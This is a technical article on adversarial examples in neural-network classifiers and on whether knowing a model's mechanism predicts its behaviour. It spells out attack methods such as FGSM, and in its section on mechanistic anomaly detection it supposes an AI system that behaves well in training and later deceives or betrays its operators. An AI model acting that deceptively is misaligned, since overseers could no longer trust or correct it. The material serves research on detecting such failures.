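# Adversarial examples as unchanged mechanisms producing wrong outputs

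## Adversarial examples and the inference from mechanism to behaviour

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within a small stated limit so that a trained model gets it wrong, even though the right answer is the same. In the standard case, a network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the network gives the altered picture a different label, often with near certainty. Researchers have studied such inputs mostly as a security problem, but they also bear on how much one can learn from a model's inner workings. Engineers may know which internal mechanism produces a model's answers and have seen it work well in every test, but adversarial examples challenge the conclusion that it will work well on the next input too.

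### Classifiers, scores and distances

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a dataset that many early experiments used, is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. When there are two classes, the classifier computes a single score, whose sign determines the class. When there are more, it computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A final step called softmax converts these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The number for the chosen class is called the model's "confidence", and it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

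The decision boundary of a two-class model is the set of inputs whose score is exactly zero. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the model's answer changes, and it depends on how distance is measured. The Euclidean norm of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The max norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit is a change with a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8, while adding 0.1 to a single pixel gives 0.1 in both norms. A limit in the max norm therefore lets an attacker change every pixel at once, as long as no pixel changes by more than the limit.

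For example, the linear score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 5 at the input (2, 1). The nearest boundary point in Euclidean distance is (1.4, 0.2), exactly 1 away. In the max norm, the boundary is only 5/7 (about 0.71) away, because lowering both coordinates by that amount brings the score to zero. In general, the Euclidean margin of a linear classifier is the size of the score divided by the Euclidean norm of the weights, and the max-norm margin is the size of the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Deep networks have no such simple formula, and an attack that finds a wrong answer at some distance shows only that the margin is no larger than that distance.

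Given a model f, an input x that f classifies correctly and a perturbation limit ε, the attacker looks for a change δ whose norm is at most ε and for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x). *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) gives essentially this definition and notes that it excludes some attacks, such as a conspicuous printed patch or a wholly synthetic picture. The limit is meant to ensure that the correct answer stays the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies it by the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to answer differently when every pixel changes by less than that. Many experiments use larger limits, and then the claim that the correct answer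 is unchanged depends on people still being able to recognise what the image shows.

### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result, z. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), so a unit is on and outputs z when z is positive, and is off and outputs zero otherwise. The activation pattern for an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. For inputs that share a pattern, each unit either always passes on its sum or always outputs zero, so the network is a single linear map plus a constant. The full function consists of many such linear pieces joined at their edges.

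Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. When x is positive and y is greater than x, the first two units of each layer are on, the third is off, and the output is −x. When y is positive but less than x, the first unit of the second layer is also off, and the output is −y. The inputs (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) differ by 0.01 in the max norm, but they have different activation patterns and the network applies different formulas to them. The output is −1 at both, so a small step can change the activation pattern without changing the output.

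A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern, although Stargalla and colleagues count six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. The choice of definition can change the number of regions. Their small network has seven activation patterns but only three distinct formulas (0, −x and −y), because different sets of active units can compute the same function. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set with one pattern an "activation region" and use "linear region" for a connected area on which the function has no kink. They also prove that the two counts are very similar for typical weights.

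Hanin and Rolnick also show that the set of inputs sharing an activation pattern is always convex, so if a clean image and its altered copy share a pattern, every image on the straight line between them does too. They counted these regions in small networks during training on MNIST. On a plane through the origin and two training images, the number of regions was roughly half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for a network of sixty units, and it changed little during training. This is far below the theoretical maximum for deep networks, but it still leaves many boundaries between regions for a perturbation to cross.

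### The discovery

Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they reported the same weakness in deep image-recognition networks. Biggio and colleagues observed it independently in the same year, also on MNIST, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023).

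Szegedy and colleagues took an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean norm, that would make the classifier output that label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, where the loss is the quantity that training reduces. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one example, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a varied set of altered pictures all as "ostrich".

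One MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified every training image correctly and misclassified 1.64% of the test set. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. The errors depend on the direction of the change, and random sampling around an image is a very poor way to find a direction that causes them.

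Networks also tend to give these wrong answers with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this a year later, using a one-step attack that takes little computation. With a max-norm limit of 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (similar to a ReLU network, but each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size, a quarter of the full pixel range, are quite visible, but MNIST digits are close to pure black and white and people still read them without trouble. Much smaller changes are enough on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a picture by moving each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

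Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that the examples carried over from one model to another. They made adversarial digits for one network and fed them to separately trained networks with other architectures. They describe the share that still caused errors as "relatively large", which is generous, since it ranged from 2% to about 20% among the three networks with hidden layers. Still, random noise of size 0.1 produced error rates under 1% in all three, so some of the adversarial effect was clearly carrying over. They then split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on one half caused a modest number of errors in a network trained only on the other, and many more when they amplified the changes.

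Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of the training sample. Szegedy and colleagues described low-probability "pockets" scattered among ordinary images. On this view, the network behaves erratically at these points but not on normal inputs. This does not explain transfer well, because separately trained networks should be erratic in different places, and Szegedy and colleagues took their results as evidence against mere overfitting. Adversarial examples do not require depth either. The same experiments included linear classifiers, which have no nonlinear layers, and changes averaging between 0.06 and 0.14 per pixel reduced their accuracy to zero.

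Two later accounts dropped the idea of erratic behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they act too much like linear functions, so that many tiny changes add up. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks rely on patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. On both accounts, the computation that gives right answers on clean inputs also gives the wrong answers on adversarial ones. This is literally true of linear models and constructed cases. In the deep networks researchers have checked, however, the adversarial image usually lies in a different linear region from the clean one, so the mechanism can be called "unchanged" only in a looser sense.

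### From mechanism to behaviour

Tests of a model's behaviour cover a finite set of inputs, and a model in use will receive others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks compute their outputs), contrasts two ways of learning about a model. Behavioural study treats the model as a black box and collects pairs of inputs and outputs, while mechanistic study examines the activations and parameters that produce the outputs. Part of the appeal of mechanistic study is that a mechanism seems to carry over to inputs nobody has tried.

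Several works on interpretability express this hope. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracts interpretable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes a "test set for safety" that could show whether models that appear safe in training will be safe in deployment. This would require the analysis to hold on data unlike the data it was based on. The paper reports, as an encouraging sign, that features learned from text alone also responded sensibly to images, but it warns against inferring too much from this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists adversarial examples among the failures that understanding internal mechanisms could help predict, even if no test had revealed them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that model evaluation should include examining mechanisms, because this could catch a plausible output that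 rests on a shortcut, provided that the methods reliably find the same mechanism from one run to the next.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that finds the internal mechanism behind a language model's correct answers on a task, then predicts whether its answer to an unfamiliar input will be correct by checking whether the same mechanism is at work there. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) applies a similar approach to small models that classify strings of parentheses. The training data fit two rules equally well, one that counts opening and closing parentheses and one that checks whether they nest properly. The rules give different results for strings such as ")(", which has equal counts but does not nest properly. The models' internal representations of the training data indicated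 which rule each model would follow on such strings. In a second task, turning statements into questions, an attention pattern helped to predict the models' answers to unfamiliar inputs, but removing it left those answers unchanged, so a structure can help to predict behaviour without being the mechanism that produces it.

None of these works states the underlying argument in its barest form, and most of them hedge it. Written out, the mechanism-to-behaviour inference has three premises:

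1. On the tested inputs, mechanism M behaved safely.
2. M handles the new input.
3. What M does safely on tested inputs, it does safely on every input it handles.

Conclusion: M will handle the new input safely.

For a classifier, "safely" means "correctly", and M may be anything from a single linear formula to the set of units that causally affect the output. Adversarial examples test premise 3 because the right answer is known, the network's weights are unchanged, and, on both later accounts of the cause, the same computation classifies the clean input correctly and the altered version incorrectly. Where either account is correct, M can classify every tested input correctly and still misclassify an input that it processes in the same way and that looks identical to one of them to the human eye.

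## What "the same mechanism" can mean

Inferring behaviour from mechanism M assumes that M handles the new input. Whether it does depends on which of at least five meanings we give to "the same mechanism". Two inputs may share the network's weights, a linear region, a path, a set of features or an explanation of the output. They can share some of these but not others, even in a network with only two hidden units.

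### Functions and their values

The word "mechanism" sometimes means a function and sometimes what happens when the function runs on one input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two. It describes a network as a set of variables (its inputs, units and outputs), each with a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. A solution is a full set of values that satisfies all the functions at once, and an ordinary layered network has exactly one solution for each input. A new input therefore changes the values but not the units' functions. Researchers can also change a function itself, for example by replacing a unit's output with a constant, to test whether the unit matters.

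A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to compare the five senses:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
score = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (1, 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Altered: (1.06, 0.34) | 1.4 | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Distant: (0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Suppose the right answer is "positive" for all three inputs. The altered input is then an adversarial example, made by an attacker who moved each coordinate of the clean one by 0.06. The distant input is much further from the clean one, and the network classifies it correctly.

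### Weights, regions, paths and features

"The same mechanism" can mean that the network applies the same functions, with the same weights, to both inputs. This is true of every pair of inputs unless someone retrains or edits the network in between. It holds for good and bad networks alike, so the shared weights give no reason to expect that a network that got one input right will get another right.

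**Same linear region.** Both inputs have the same activation pattern, so the network applies the same linear formula to them. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) shows how to calculate this formula. With one hidden layer, it comes from dropping the units that are off and multiplying out the remaining weights. When both units of the small network are on, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to −x₁ + 3x₂. When only h₁ is on, the score is x₁ + x₂.

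Both units are on at the clean and the altered input, so the same formula applies to both. It gives −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 for the clean input and −1.06 + 1.02 = −0.04 for the altered one, so the two inputs share a region but get opposite answers. At the distant input h₂ is off and the other formula applies, yet the answer is the same as for the clean input. Sharing a region is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for getting the same answer, because a linear formula can change sign within its region and two different formulas can agree in sign. When Singla and Feizi calculate a distance within which the answer cannot change, they allow for the nearest adversarial example to be either inside or outside the clean input's region. In the deep networks that researchers have checked, adversarial images usually lie outside it.

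**Same path.** A path is the set of units or connections that causally affect the output on a given input. One way to find it is to set each unit's output to zero in turn and see whether the score changes. At the clean input both units matter, since the score falls to −1.2 without h₁ and rises to 1.4 without h₂. Both also matter at the altered input, where the score is −1.44 without h₁ and 1.4 without h₂. Only h₁ matters at the distant input, because h₂ is already zero there.

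A path is a narrower notion than the network's wiring. Geiger and colleagues define one variable as depending on another if changing the second would change the first under at least one setting of the remaining variables. By that definition, the score depends on h₂ at every input, even those where h₂ is off.

In a large network, almost every active unit will move the score a little, so a useful definition of a path needs some threshold, and the choice of threshold can reverse the result. Suppose a unit counts only if removing it changes the answer. The path is then h₁ alone at the clean and distant inputs and h₂ alone at the altered input, so the clean input now shares its path with the distant input and not with the altered one. This definition seems to track the answers better, but only because every positive score in this network depends on h₁ in this way and every negative score on h₂,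 so the path is just a restatement of the answer.

**Same features** means that the score at both inputs is computed from the same list of features with the same weights, although the features' values may differ. With h₁ and h₂ as the features and 1 and −2 as the weights, this is true of all three inputs. It is true of any network of this type if the features are just the units of its last hidden layer, but then the claim adds nothing to "same weights". The claim becomes informative when researchers identify the features in some other way, say as fur texture or ear shape, and check that these account for the score.

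A list of that kind may work on ordinary inputs but leave something out on a new one. h₁ is 1.4 at both the clean and the altered input, so someone who explained the clean score by h₁ alone would expect the same score at the altered input. They would be wrong by 0.24, because the whole change comes through h₂.

### The normal reason for an output

Two inputs can also share an explanation of why the network produced its output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this idea, using a diamond in a vault as its main example. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show. If a robber tampered with the cameras or replaced the diamond with a fake, the predicted pictures would look the same as when the diamond is safe.

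ARC proposes to start with trusted inputs, on which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers would look for the "normal reason", an explanation in terms of the model's weights and these inputs of why the model so regularly predicts a picture of a diamond. When the model predicts such a picture for a new input, they would check whether the normal reason still accounts for it. Suppose the normal reason is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms does not, so the normal reason no longer applies. ARC calls the search for such cases mechanistic anomaly detection.

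Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC researcher Mark Xu said that a model that learned to add is using the same mechanism when it receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, provided that it adds them with the same algorithm. Filan's counterexample was a model that checks the date every day and behaves well until day 50. Xu replied that if training ended on day 40, the explanation of the model's good behaviour must include the claim that the check always came out the same way. That claim is false on day 50, so he would count the mechanism as different. More generally, he would flag anything that was constant in training and later takes another value.

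This rule gives poor results on the two-unit network. If x₂ was greater than x₁ in all the trusted inputs, as it is in the distant input, h₂ was always zero, and the rule flags the clean input even though the network gets it right. If the trusted inputs varied in both coordinates but always had both units on, the rule gives no grounds for flagging the altered input, which the network gets wrong.

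ARC also has a version that works by degrees. Let f be a number that measures some property of the model's output, E[f] its average over the trusted inputs, and x* the new input. This version measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the factors that explain the variation among trusted inputs. Within one linear region, this is simple arithmetic. Suppose that every trusted input to the small network has x₁ = 1, with x₂ spread evenly from 0.34 to 0.46. The scores average 0.2 and vary only because x₂ varies. At the altered input, the score is 0.24 below average. The lower x₂ accounts for 0.18 of this drop, which is normal variation, and the higher x₁ accounts for the other 0.06, which is new. The new part is only a quarter of the drop, but it changes the answer, because the score at (1, 0.34) is still positive at 0.02. If the trusted inputs had also varied enough in x₁, the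 whole drop would have counted as normal.

Large networks do not divide up so neatly, and ARC says it has no adequate definition of "explanation" for them. Many reasons may apply at once, and the researchers may not know which ones involve tampering. ARC therefore suggests a cautious rule. Suppose the diamond appears safe for three separate reasons, which account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases, and the researchers are confident that tampering accounts for less than 1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The two common reasons form such a set, so the rule flags a new input that depends entirely on the rare one. The rule can raise false alarms. If there are a billion equally common and harmless reasons, and the allowance for tampering is one in a billion, then each reason is rare enough to look suspicious.

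### How broadly to draw a reason

A more serious kind of false alarm occurs when a model does something good that it never had to do before. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, it always appeared safe because no one had touched it. When the model stops the first robber, the diamond appears safe for a new reason, and the method may flag this defence just as it would flag tampering.

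In the interview with Filan, Xu answers by applying the test to only part of the causal chain. The diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but it may be in the vault for any reason. To pick out the relevant part, he imagines two sensors, a camera and a scale, that each detect a diamond in half of the training cases. If the detections were independent, both sensors would detect a diamond in a quarter of cases, but they both do in half, because a real diamond sets off both. A robber who fooled each sensor separately would produce the same pair of readings without this common cause. ARC has not worked out whether the idea can work in a real network.

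*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, doubts that any way of drawing the boundary will give the right verdicts. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI system guarding the vault builds its own swarm to shoot them down. It is hard to define "the usual reason" so that it covers this defence but excludes tampering with the cameras. Under a broad definition, a deceptive system that always does whatever will bring it more power in the long run behaves well in training and later betrays its operators for the same reason. The two-unit network has a small version of this ambiguity. "The score is positive because h₁ exceeds 2h₂" is true of both the clean and the distant input, while "the score is positive because h₂ is off" is true only of the distant one.

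Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, notes that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism and that many different explanations may fit the trusted data. He suggests detecting adversarial examples as a possible test for these methods. Researchers often test them on backdoors, which are hidden triggers deliberately trained into a model, but adversarial examples may be a better stand-in for deception because nobody trained the model to fail on them. However, it is unclear whether a good detector should flag them. If a network labels ordinary cats by their fur texture and an attacker adds a faint trace of that texture to a picture of a dog, the network labels the picture "cat" for its normal reason.

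### Whether different mechanisms can be told apart

Even with a good definition, it might take too much computation to tell two mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test for prime numbers as an example. To test a number n, one picks a random smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n and checks whether the remainder is a. Prime numbers pass for every a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers.

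The numbers 563 and 561 pass the test for different reasons. A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. Since 563 is prime, its only prime factor is itself, and 562 divides 562. The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and it passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test gives the same result for both numbers and does not reveal their factors. In ARC's analogy, a prime number corresponds to a happy person whose smiling face appears on the sensors, and a Carmichael number such as 561 corresponds to sensors that someone has tampered with to show a smiling face anyway.

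Mathematicians have since found efficient tests that separate the two kinds of number, so this is not a true counterexample. ARC knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient method can distinguish them. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before the better ones, and there is no obvious way to derive a better test from it automatically. ARC's rough guess was a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If no efficient method exists, researchers will have no practical way to check which mechanism was at work in a particular case, even by studying the model's internals.

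According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, nobody has turned the proposal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside to work on explaining why models perform well in the first place. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director likewise expects that the main obstacle will be finding explanations at all.

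### Which senses imply which

| Sense | Clean and altered inputs (opposite answers) | Clean and distant inputs (same answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same |
| Linear region | Same | Different |
| Path, counting units that change the score | Same | Different |
| Path, counting units that change the answer | Different | Same |
| Features h₁ and h₂, with weights 1 and −2 | Same | Same |
| Explanation | Three quarters the same, if only x₂ varied in the trusted inputs | Same for "h₁ exceeds 2h₂", different for "h₂ is off" |

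A fixed network uses the same weights for every input, so "same weights" is the weakest sense of "the same mechanism". It holds whenever any of the other senses does, but it doesn't imply an informative version of any of them.

If a path is defined as the units whose removal changes the score, two inputs in the same region always share a path in a network with one hidden layer, but not always in a deeper one. With one hidden layer, the path consists of the units that are on and have a nonzero outgoing weight, so it is the same throughout a region. In a deeper network, an early unit may feed two later units whose effects on the score cancel out. Removing the early unit then changes nothing at an input where both later units stay on, but it changes the score at another input in the same region where its removal switches one of them off. Two inputs can also share a path without sharing a region,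 because units that make no difference to the score can switch on or off without altering the path.

Inputs in the same region share features if raw pixel values count as features, since each pixel's overall weight is constant throughout a region. They need not share features from a list drawn up by researchers, as the failed explanation by h₁ alone shows. Inputs can also share features without sharing a region or path. The clean and the distant input share h₁ and h₂ as features but are in different regions, and their paths also differ if a path includes every unit that changes the score.

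Whether two inputs share an explanation is largely independent of whether they share a mechanism in the other senses. A broad explanation can cover inputs in different regions, with different paths. The same parts of a model might also be active for different reasons. ARC imagines a model that predicts videos honestly in training and gives deliberately wrong predictions once in use. ARC expects the same parts of the model to be active in both cases but hopes to tell them apart anyway. The predictions vary with the model's beliefs about the world in training, and with its strategy later. A comparison of regions or paths could miss this difference.

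## The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation combines simple arithmetic about linear classifiers with the claim that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand, but the claim about deep networks depends on experiments.

### How small changes add up

A linear score is w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each input value times its weight. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε does the most damage by moving every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative (or the reverse, to lower the score). Each value then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and no two contributions cancel:

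w·(ε sign(w)) = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Here n is the number of input values and m is the mean absolute weight.

Suppose a logistic model classifies 784-pixel images, every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and an attack changes each pixel by ε = 0.1. Each pixel moves the score by only 0.005, but together they move it by 3.92. If the clean score is 2, the model gives the positive class a probability of 88%. The attack lowers the score to −1.92, and the same model now gives the negative class 87%.

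Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the contributions of 0.005 mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The attack changes the score by 28 times that amount. To cancel a score of 2, the noise would have to fall more than 14 standard deviations from its average, which will not happen in any feasible number of tries.

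The change is hard to see because no pixel moves by more than 0.1, but the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", a message hidden in a picture by chance. A linear model responds only to the part of the input that lines up with its weights, even when the rest is much stronger.

The factor of 28 is the square root of 784, which follows from a general result. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier with d inputs tolerates random noise larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √d. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve little. That could explain why noise nearly twice the size of the adversarial changes caused no errors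 in one of Szegedy and colleagues' networks. This condition is much weaker than linearity of the whole function, since a network can bend in many places and still have a nearly flat boundary close to the data. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports that the leading image networks of its time approximately met the condition.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but at each input it has a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about δ·∇J, where J is the loss and ∇J its gradient. This is the same kind of sum as w·δ, so the most damaging change within the limit has the same form:

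δ = ε sign(∇J)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran an optimiser for each image. For a two-class linear model, the gradient is a multiple of w at every input, so FGSM finds the worst change exactly. In a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst change, because the gradient may differ between the clean image and the altered one.

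The altered input in the two-unit network above was an FGSM example with ε = 0.06. The score near the clean input is −x₁ + 3x₂, so the attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂. The predicted fall in the score, 0.06 × (1 + 3) = 0.24, is exact because the two inputs are in the same linear region.

Goodfellow and colleagues had a reason to expect the method to work on much larger networks. Engineers choose ReLU and maxout units because these units behave almost linearly, which makes networks easier to train. For the same reason, they usually tune networks with S-shaped units carefully to keep the units on the nearly straight part of the curve. If these choices make networks close enough to linear, an attack designed for linear models should work on them too.

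### The experiments of 2014

The networks in these experiments were small even for their time, and the results now matter mainly as the original evidence for the linearity explanation. All but one of the models in the table classified MNIST digits, and the other classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Model | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
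| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression (linear, ten classes) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network trained with random ±ε noise | 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network trained with uniform noise up to ε | 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Maxout network trained on FGSM examples | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
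| Radial-basis-function network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of clean 3s and 7s. The attack added one fixed pattern to every image of one digit and subtracted it from every image of the other, which raised the error rate to 99%. The model has only one linear map, and its weights were the same in both tests, so an unchanged mechanism produced the errors.

The results for maxout networks are weaker evidence for linearity. They show that following the gradient at a clean image leads to errors, but this can also happen if the function bends along the way. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the class scores as they increased ε, though for only one image of a digit. The scores rose and fell in conspicuously straight pieces, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε. But a maxout network is built out of linear pieces, so its scores must form straight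 pieces along any line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that clean images and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions.

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to vary linearity directly by training several MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They then attacked the networks with FGSM. Networks with smaller weights had clearly lower confidence on the attacked images, but the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, and Li and colleagues concluded that they could not attribute the loss of accuracy to linearity. Their test was not well suited to the question, because smaller weights can lower confidence without changing how linear a network is. For example, halving all the weights and constants in a network's last layer halves every class score, which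 lowers the confidence but changes none of the answers.

The radial-basis-function (RBF) network is a better comparison. Its units respond strongly only near a stored point, so it cannot keep growing more certain as an input moves in one direction. It still got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, but its confidence in those answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" in this limited sense. But shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper network the team built with enough of this kind of nonlinearity to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data. They suspected a trade-off between being easy to train and being hard to fool.

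Linear models also make confident predictions far from any data, because a linear score keeps growing in the direction of its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to their MNIST models. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images, softmax regression for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none. This pattern fits the linearity explanation, although the images are not adversarial examples, since they have no right answer.

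### Training against the attack

Changing a linear model's weights cannot make it much more robust to adversarial examples. To resist small changes to the input, its score would have to stay flat around each training image and still differ between classes, but a linear score has the same slope everywhere. A network with a hidden layer can in principle compute a function that is flat near the data and steep elsewhere, but ordinary training does not require it to.

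Goodfellow and colleagues trained the maxout network to resist the attack by giving equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the network changed. This adversarial training reduced the network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly improved accuracy on clean digits and made the first-layer weights more localised and easier to interpret. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the 17.9% figure doesn't show how the network would perform against a stronger attack.

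Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as the table shows, because noise has an average dot product of zero with any weight vector and so rarely changes the network's score by much. A penalty on the absolute size of the first-layer weights did no better. Even at a strength of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε in the attack, the network's error on its training images stayed above 5%, and weaker penalties brought no benefit.

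The experiments also tested two rival explanations. One was that the errors come from quirks of individual networks, so averaging many networks should cancel them. But an ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the images designed to fool all twelve, and 87.9% of those designed to fool only one of them. The other was that classifiers never learn what real digits look like, so a generative model, which is trained to represent the digits themselves, should resist the attack. One such model had an error rate of 97.5%.

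### Why examples transfer between models

On the linear view, any change to an input can fool a model if it is large enough and lines up well enough with the gradient. Adversarial examples should therefore fill broad areas rather than scattered pockets, and a change that fools one model should often fool another whose weights point in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. This would explain why different models often give an adversarial image the same wrong label.

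They tested this by making adversarial digits for a maxout network and showing them to a softmax regression, which is linear, and to an RBF network, which is not. On digits that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax model gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap is due to the RBF network making fewer mistakes. Among digits that both it and the maxout network got wrong, the softmax model gave the same label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for the RBF network was 54.3%.

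The linear model agrees more often, as the hypothesis predicts. But with nine wrong labels to choose from, the RBF network's 54.3% agreement is also far above chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues could explain it only by supposing that the RBF network has a strong linear component too. Another possibility is that all three models learned the same brittle patterns from the data, which does not require any of them to be linear.

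### Tanay and Griffin's objection

The shift εmn grows with the number of inputs n, but the clean score w·x may grow too. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that this score is also a sum over n inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n increases, the score and the shift grow in proportion.

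If the 784-pixel image above has a clean score of 3, the attacker needs an ε of about 0.077, which is 3 divided by 39.2, the sum of the absolute weights. Enlarging the image to 200 × 200 pixels without changing the size of the weights raises their sum to 2,000 and the score to about 153, so the attacker still needs an ε of about 0.077.

Tanay and Griffin ran this experiment on 3s and 7s, using a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise. The error rate on clean images was 2.7% at both sizes. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the digits required a change with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both changes have a root mean square of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool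 with fifty times as many dimensions.

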